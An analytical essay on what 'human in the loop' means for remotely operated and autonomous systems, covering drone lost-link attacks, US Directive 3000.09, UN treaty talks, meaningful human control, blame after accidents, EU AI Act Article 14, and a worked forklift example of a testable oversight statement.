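The pilot had full authority until he shut down the transmitter, and the aircraft followed the console's commands exactly. He then handed authority to a routine designed for an aircraft with a working engine, when he could no longer check whether the engine was running. The accident suggests testing lost-link routines together with other failures, since a fault on the aircraft may be the reason the link went down. As a single case from 2006, it is weak evidence of how often today's aircraft crash.

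### Small drones and jammed links

A large drone that loses its link usually has altitude and fuel to spare, but a small attack drone may be seconds from its target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. An attack by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using video from its camera, can require three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to strike.

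Most of these drones need a continuous link. Jamming, hills or distance can break it, and the drone then usually crashes or drifts off course.

Last-phase guidance is meant to prevent this. A person selects a target on the screen, and software on the drone keeps steering it toward the target even if the link fails. In the blending notation, β is then 1 until impact.

A CSIS paper co-written by Kateryna Bondar describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine. Bondar reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If that is even roughly right, it explains why armies want the technology. But no published experiment supports the figure, and a hit rate doesn't measure how often the target was still the right one to hit.

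Some drones choose the target themselves. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The drones chose whom to hit within an area that people had selected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to weapons of this kind.

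It is hard to establish how common such weapons are. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The Bakhmut attack was reportedly a one-time test, and the account of it relies heavily on a manufacturer with an interest in making its drones appear capable. The evidence for drones that guide themselves to a target after a person has chosen it is considerably stronger than the evidence for regular use of drones that choose their own targets.

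### Was the decision already complete?

Defenders of last-phase guidance argue that the person completed the decision to attack by selecting the target. Armies have used "fire and forget" missiles on that basis for decades, and few people would say that such a missile decides to attack. On this view, the jamming is irrelevant because it interrupts only the weapon's delivery.

Critics reply that selecting a target is only part of the decision, because a person with a working link can still notice a mistake or a bystander and call off the attack before impact. Once the link has failed, the drone continues the attack and the operator can no longer cancel it.

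An example with invented times can test both positions. The link fails just as an operator confirms a parked military truck as the target. With a working link, the operator would have needed 2 seconds to notice a change and order the drone away, and the messages would have taken another 0.3 seconds. In this example, the drone could turn away immediately.

| Selection to impact | Period in which a new event could still have led to a recall | Distance a pedestrian could walk before impact |
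|---|---|---|
| 3 s | First 0.7 s | 4.5 m |
| 10 s | First 7.7 s | 15 m |
| 40 s | First 37.7 s | 60 m |

If a bus stops beside the truck 5 seconds after the selection, the 3-second attack is already over. In the other two attacks, an order to turn away would have arrived at 7.3 seconds, in time to save the passengers, if the link had not failed.

If the bus had arrived after 1 second, the operator could not have stopped the 3-second attack even over a perfect link, because the order would have come 0.3 seconds after impact. The defenders are nearly right about an attack that short, since the operator had little left to decide. But the critics are right about the 40-second attack, because the operator's knowledge of the scene is up to 40 seconds old, long enough for a car moving at 10 meters per second to arrive from 400 meters away.

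How much delay is safe depends on the target's surroundings, so no single number of seconds can serve as a limit. A truck alone in an open field may be as safe to attack after a 40-second delay as after a 3-second one, while a truck at a bus stop may not be safe to attack after 5 seconds.

The comparison with older missiles holds for recall, because many of those can't be called back either. But someone firing such a missile knows this at launch and has to judge the scene for the whole flight. A drone operator may mark a truck while still expecting to watch it and change their mind. If the link fails and the software treats the mark as a final order, the operator never made the decision that the defenders say was complete. The same objection as for the drone also applies to a missile that flies for 40 seconds toward a busy road. The precedent shows only that armies have accepted this loss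 of control.

Defenders can also point to accuracy. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper saying that automated identification, tracking and engagement can hit military targets more precisely and with less risk to civilians. A drone that loses its link and has no other guidance may also fall on someone. These are good reasons to guide it to a safe place as well as to a target, but precise guidance toward the truck does not protect the passengers on the bus.

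The operator can recover some authority by setting limits before the link fails, such as a maximum time, a permitted area, and an instruction to break off if the drone loses sight of the target. With a 6-second limit, the 3-second attack would go ahead and the other two would end before impact. The limit would be cruder than a person's judgment because it would also end attacks on trucks in empty fields.

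### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires them to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it.

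The directive also doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase didn't appear in the department's policy. Analysts use it for what the directive calls semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets once activated, even if operators supervise it and can stop it.

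The directive's semi-autonomous category expressly includes guidance that homes in on the selected target, which supports the defenders' position on classification. Under the directive, a drone that finishes an attack after losing its link is semi-autonomous if a person chose the target, however long the flight lasts and even if nobody can call it back.

The category can change during the flight, though. For example, the truck may drive behind a building and the software may pick up a different truck of the same model. Under the directive, a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group", so a drone designed to switch trucks in this way would be selecting a target itself, which makes it autonomous. An assessor therefore has to find out what the software does when it loses the original target, which a successful demonstration may not show.

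Procedures can also determine a weapon's category. The directive counts some "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous because crews use them in ways that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons could act fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The same drone could therefore change category if its crew followed different instructions.

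Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Purely semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against certain attacks are exempt, provided the supervised weapons target equipment and not people.

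The directive requires both kinds of weapon to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A drone whose link is jammed can't get that input, so it has to stop. This rule would protect the bus passengers in the 40-second attack if the operator had intended a shorter one, but the directive sets no maximum time, and someone has to turn the intention into a limit that the software can apply.

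### Whether the directive has changed

The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and last published a revision in January 2023. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December no new version appeared to be public.

The policy could still have changed. The law requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so the committees could learn of a revision before the public does.

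In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned about a rapid revision and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. CSIS wants a revision to define autonomous weapons more broadly, so that the term covers software that selects targets and directs other weapons as well as the drone or missile that strikes.

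That proposal shows a weakness in the defenders' case. They say the human decision is made when the target is selected, but software may already have found the truck, labeled it as military and put it at the top of a list. If the person contributes as little to the selection as in Douer and Meyer's weapon calculation, that contribution isn't enough to establish human control over the attack that follows.

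The department has also opposed limits set by its suppliers. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the department took coercive measures against the company. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the rejection of those restrictions a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. This prediction comes from a campaigning organization, but the concern behind it is reasonable because the department can rewrite or waive its own directive.

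### The UN talks

International law does not settle the question either. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of arms. Its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty, but they could not agree on a mandate, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

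Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying reporting by the Guardian, says the talks ended just before 5 a.m. on November 21. Instead of agreeing on a treaty mandate, the conference asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny emphasizes Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both the United States and Russia.

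Support for a treaty was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from midway through the conference. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so a large majority could not overrule the objectors.

The new mandate keeps the consensus rule, so the same countries can block any text they dislike. Even governments that want human involvement describe it differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American "human judgment" with British policy, which uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". A drone that finishes a 40-second attack after losing its link to the operator might satisfy "human judgment" but not "meaningful human control", if a government thinks control includes being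 able to call off the attack.

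## What a "human in the loop" claim should state

The phrase "human in the loop" leaves open which decision the person makes, at what delay they can still make it, what information they have, and whether they can stop the machine afterward. It applies both to the dairy worker who flushes a tank at every alert and to the agent in Michigan who answered one question about a school bus in Texas. The US weapons directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as vague.

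### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known attempt to define a stronger standard. It argues that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may have too little information or too few options to do more than react.

Their account adapts a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it would have responded to good reasons to act differently, and if that process is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. For machines, the conditions become:

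- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the situation were different, so a good record doesn't prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photos. A remotely driven vehicle that has never hit anyone on an empty test track might have a similar flaw. An assessor can check by putting a dummy in the vehicle's path.

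The reasons a system tracks don't have to be the operator's. If a remote driver presses the accelerator but the car stays within the speed limit, it is tracking the reasons of lawmakers. The condition can therefore hold during an outage, when no operator can intervene. But people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and the account doesn't settle that. Meeting both conditions also doesn't guarantee good behavior, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet them.

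Tracing can fail even when every job is assigned to a named person. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander will answer for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Remote surgery could have the same gap if the engineers know what the recovery software does after a 2-second outage but the surgeon, who expects to answer for the operation, does not.

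### When software corrects a slip

If a remote surgeon's hand slips toward an artery and the software holds the instrument back, the robot does not follow the surgeon's command but does what the surgeon wanted.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worked out the tracking condition for cars that share the driving with a person. They rank reasons from near ones, such as turning left now, to distant ones, such as getting home safely. As Tiebosch (2024) explains in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, one rule they give as an illustration is to follow a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. Under that rule, overriding the slip satisfies the tracking condition better than copying it would.

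It can weaken tracing at the same time. If the correction is smooth, the surgeon may never learn that the hand slipped or that the software corrected it. After a hundred such corrections, the surgeon will have a false impression of how accurately they work at that delay. If the surgeon then moves toward the artery on purpose, to clamp it, the software may treat the movement as another slip.

Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency, including work by Wen and colleagues, supports the tracking condition. But the students who steered a moving dot in Wen's experiment felt in control without understanding what the system was doing, and the tracing condition requires that understanding. Signaling each correction and listing them all after the operation would help operators understand what the system did.

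### Who absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who is nominally in control can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The pilots were on board, but they flew the Airbus through a computer. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computer stopped protecting against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. A pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

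The nose rose so far that the computer classed the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the control stick, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. All 228 people on board died.

French investigators included the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

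In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, and both said they would appeal the conviction. "Solely" may go too far, because Elish herself thinks the pilots had enough information to react, even though the system made it hard to use. Still, the case shows that blame can move off the operator, though it took the families 17 years of litigation.

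Elish studied public perceptions, mostly in the United States. A few famous accidents also can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. She gives a counterexample herself, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because the technician had no way of knowing about the overdoses.

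Remote operators are more exposed to blame than that technician, because they usually did see something, but too late. In the earlier example of the robot arm and the bottle, an investigator could correctly write in the accident report that the operator didn't press the stop button until the arm hit the bottle. A reader who didn't know about the delay would probably blame the operator.

### What oversight policies assume

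*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on algorithms such as those that produce the risk scores some judges see before sentencing. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

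Green found that most research contradicts what these policies assume, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police who checked facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces over-reliance without eliminating it. Green concludes that such policies give false reassurance and shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who use it.

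These findings don't transfer directly to remote operation. A wrong risk score may look just like a right one, but people can see a robot pick up the wrong object, and those in the sorting experiment usually caught such errors. Still, a company that promises human oversight without having tested it is assuming, as the policies do, that the oversight works. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to publish that evidence for public review and approval before they use the algorithm.

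Some guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign that oversight is real, but Green objects that an algorithm needing many overrides should be improved or dropped. A low count for a remote operator is just as hard to interpret, since the machine could be reliable or the operator could be inattentive. Testing whether the operator catches planted faults can distinguish the two.

### Operators who can refuse

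A company might reply that its operators are trained and paid, and can refuse the work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give this reply some support. They argue that pilots should check beforehand whether an aircraft's systems will let them do what duty requires. A pilot who skips that check and is later "locked-in" may be responsible for the result, much as a drunk driver is responsible for having chosen to drink.

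But much of what pilots know about an aircraft comes from other people, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say designers also have a duty to make the check possible. A remote operator can't meaningfully accept or refuse a risk without knowing the longest delay, how the software alters commands and what the machine does during an outage. Training can teach the operator what to look for, but it can't shorten the delay. An operator who would lose their job for refusing a risk also has little real freedom to refuse it.

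Another reply is that somebody has to answer for an accident, and a court can at least question the operator. Elish agrees that people should answer, because machines can't. But a court can also question an engineer who set a timeout and a manager who assigned six vehicles to one operator.

Companies may also object that detailed claims are expensive to support and easy to quote against them. Tests with rare planted faults are expensive because they take many runs. It is therefore reasonable to ask for less evidence about a camera robot in an empty pipe than about a surgical robot, but the expense doesn't justify advertising human control that nobody has measured.

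### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems;
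- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027, to listed uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices.

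A remote surgical robot could therefore come under Article 14 in 2028. Cars, civil aircraft and, since the amendments, machinery follow their own sector rules, which are supposed to include similar requirements. The act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.

Two details could exempt systems that compensate for delay from Article 14. AI in a product can count as high-risk because it is a "safety component", but the amendments exclude software intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience, and the provider decides what its software is intended for. Emergency braking would be hard to describe as a convenience, but software that smooths an operator's commands might qualify for the exclusion. Existing models also get a grace period. A robot model first sold in the EU in July 2028, for example, can generally stay on sale without meeting Article 14 as long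 as its design doesn't change significantly.

Article 14 sets no limit on delay or response time, and it doesn't require anyone to work out which decisions the overseer can make in time. An inspector could argue that oversight isn't "effective" if the stop command arrives too late, and future standards may make this explicit. But on a literal reading, the stop button on the robot arm that hit the bottle complies, because pressing it brings the arm to a safe halt. Lawmakers can be more specific. Germany's remote driving regulation, for example, ties speed to a delay of 0.2 seconds.

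### A statement that someone could test

In a hypothetical example, an operator remotely drives a forklift through a warehouse where people also walk. Its top speed is 2 meters per second, and it brakes at 2 meters per second squared. The operator steers, while the onboard system makes small steering corrections and brakes for obstacles. Each command carries the number of the newest image on the operator's screen. The forklift calculates the round-trip delay as the time since it took that image, using only its own clock.

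The manufacturer's brochure reads: "Our AI-assisted forklifts always keep a human in the loop. A trained operator monitors every vehicle in real time and can stop it at any moment." A testable statement about the same forklift might look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decisions reserved to the operator | Which pallet to move and where; when to raise or lower the forks; whether to enter an aisle; how to respond to obstacles first visible more than 4 meters ahead |
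| Delay at which this holds | Round trip of up to 0.5 seconds; typically 0.3 |
| What the operator sees | Video up to 0.4 seconds old, with the forklift's estimated present position drawn over it; other people appear where the camera last saw them |
| What the machine does beyond that delay | Brakes to a stop, holds the load still and waits for the operator to restart it |
| Measured share | In 400 hours of normal work, the forklift came within 2 seconds of a collision 120 times; replays show that the operator's commands alone would have prevented 42 of the collisions (35%), and the other 78 needed the onboard system |
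| Override success | With rare, unannounced faults at a 0.5-second delay, operators stopped the forklift from taking the wrong pallet in 29 of 30 tests, and from hitting a dummy that its sensors missed, 5 meters ahead, in 16 of 30 |
| Disclosure to the operator | Operators receive this statement and practice the faults before their first shift; a tone sounds at every correction; they may refuse to drive, without losing pay, if the tone or the delay display fails |
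| Who answers | Operator: the reserved decisions, within the delay limit. Warehouse company: staffing, speed and layout. Manufacturer: emergency braking, steering corrections and the response to a lost link |

The 4-meter limit comes from the stopping-distance formula. With a 0.5-second delay and a 1.0-second reaction time, the forklift travels 3 meters before it brakes and 1 meter while braking. If the onboard system reacts in 0.2 seconds, it can stop the forklift within 1.4 meters. When someone steps out between 1.4 and 4 meters ahead, only the onboard system can prevent the collision.

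The brochure's claims are all defensible. A trained person is watching, the picture is less than half a second old, and the stop button always works. But the operator can't save someone who steps out 3 meters ahead, and a person walking through the warehouse could reasonably believe otherwise.

The brochure's claim is also hard to disprove unless the operator is absent or the button is broken. The longer statement would be wrong if a log showed the forklift still driving at a delay of 0.7 seconds without braking. It would also be in serious doubt if operators succeeded only 5 times out of 30 in a repeat of the dummy test.

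It also reveals a problem the manufacturer can fix. With the dummy 5 meters ahead, braking has to begin within 2 seconds, and the delay and the operator's reaction take up 1.5 of them. That leaves half a second, so a longer glance away is enough to cause a collision. Halving the top speed would leave 3.25 seconds. The warehouse could also fence off the walkways, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't safely deal with cyclists. With only 30 tests, the true success rate could be from about 36 to 70 percent, but even 70 percent would be a poor result when a failure means hitting a person.

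The figures hold only for the software, speed and network that the manufacturer tested, so the statement should give a date and a software version. The manufacturer needs to test again if any of the three changes significantly.

The last row can't settle legal liability, which courts decide. A company could also use it to build a moral crumple zone by assigning all responsibility to the operator, but the other rows provide a check on that. If the manufacturer held the operator responsible for hitting a pedestrian who stepped out 3 meters ahead, its own figures would show that the operator could not have prevented the collision.
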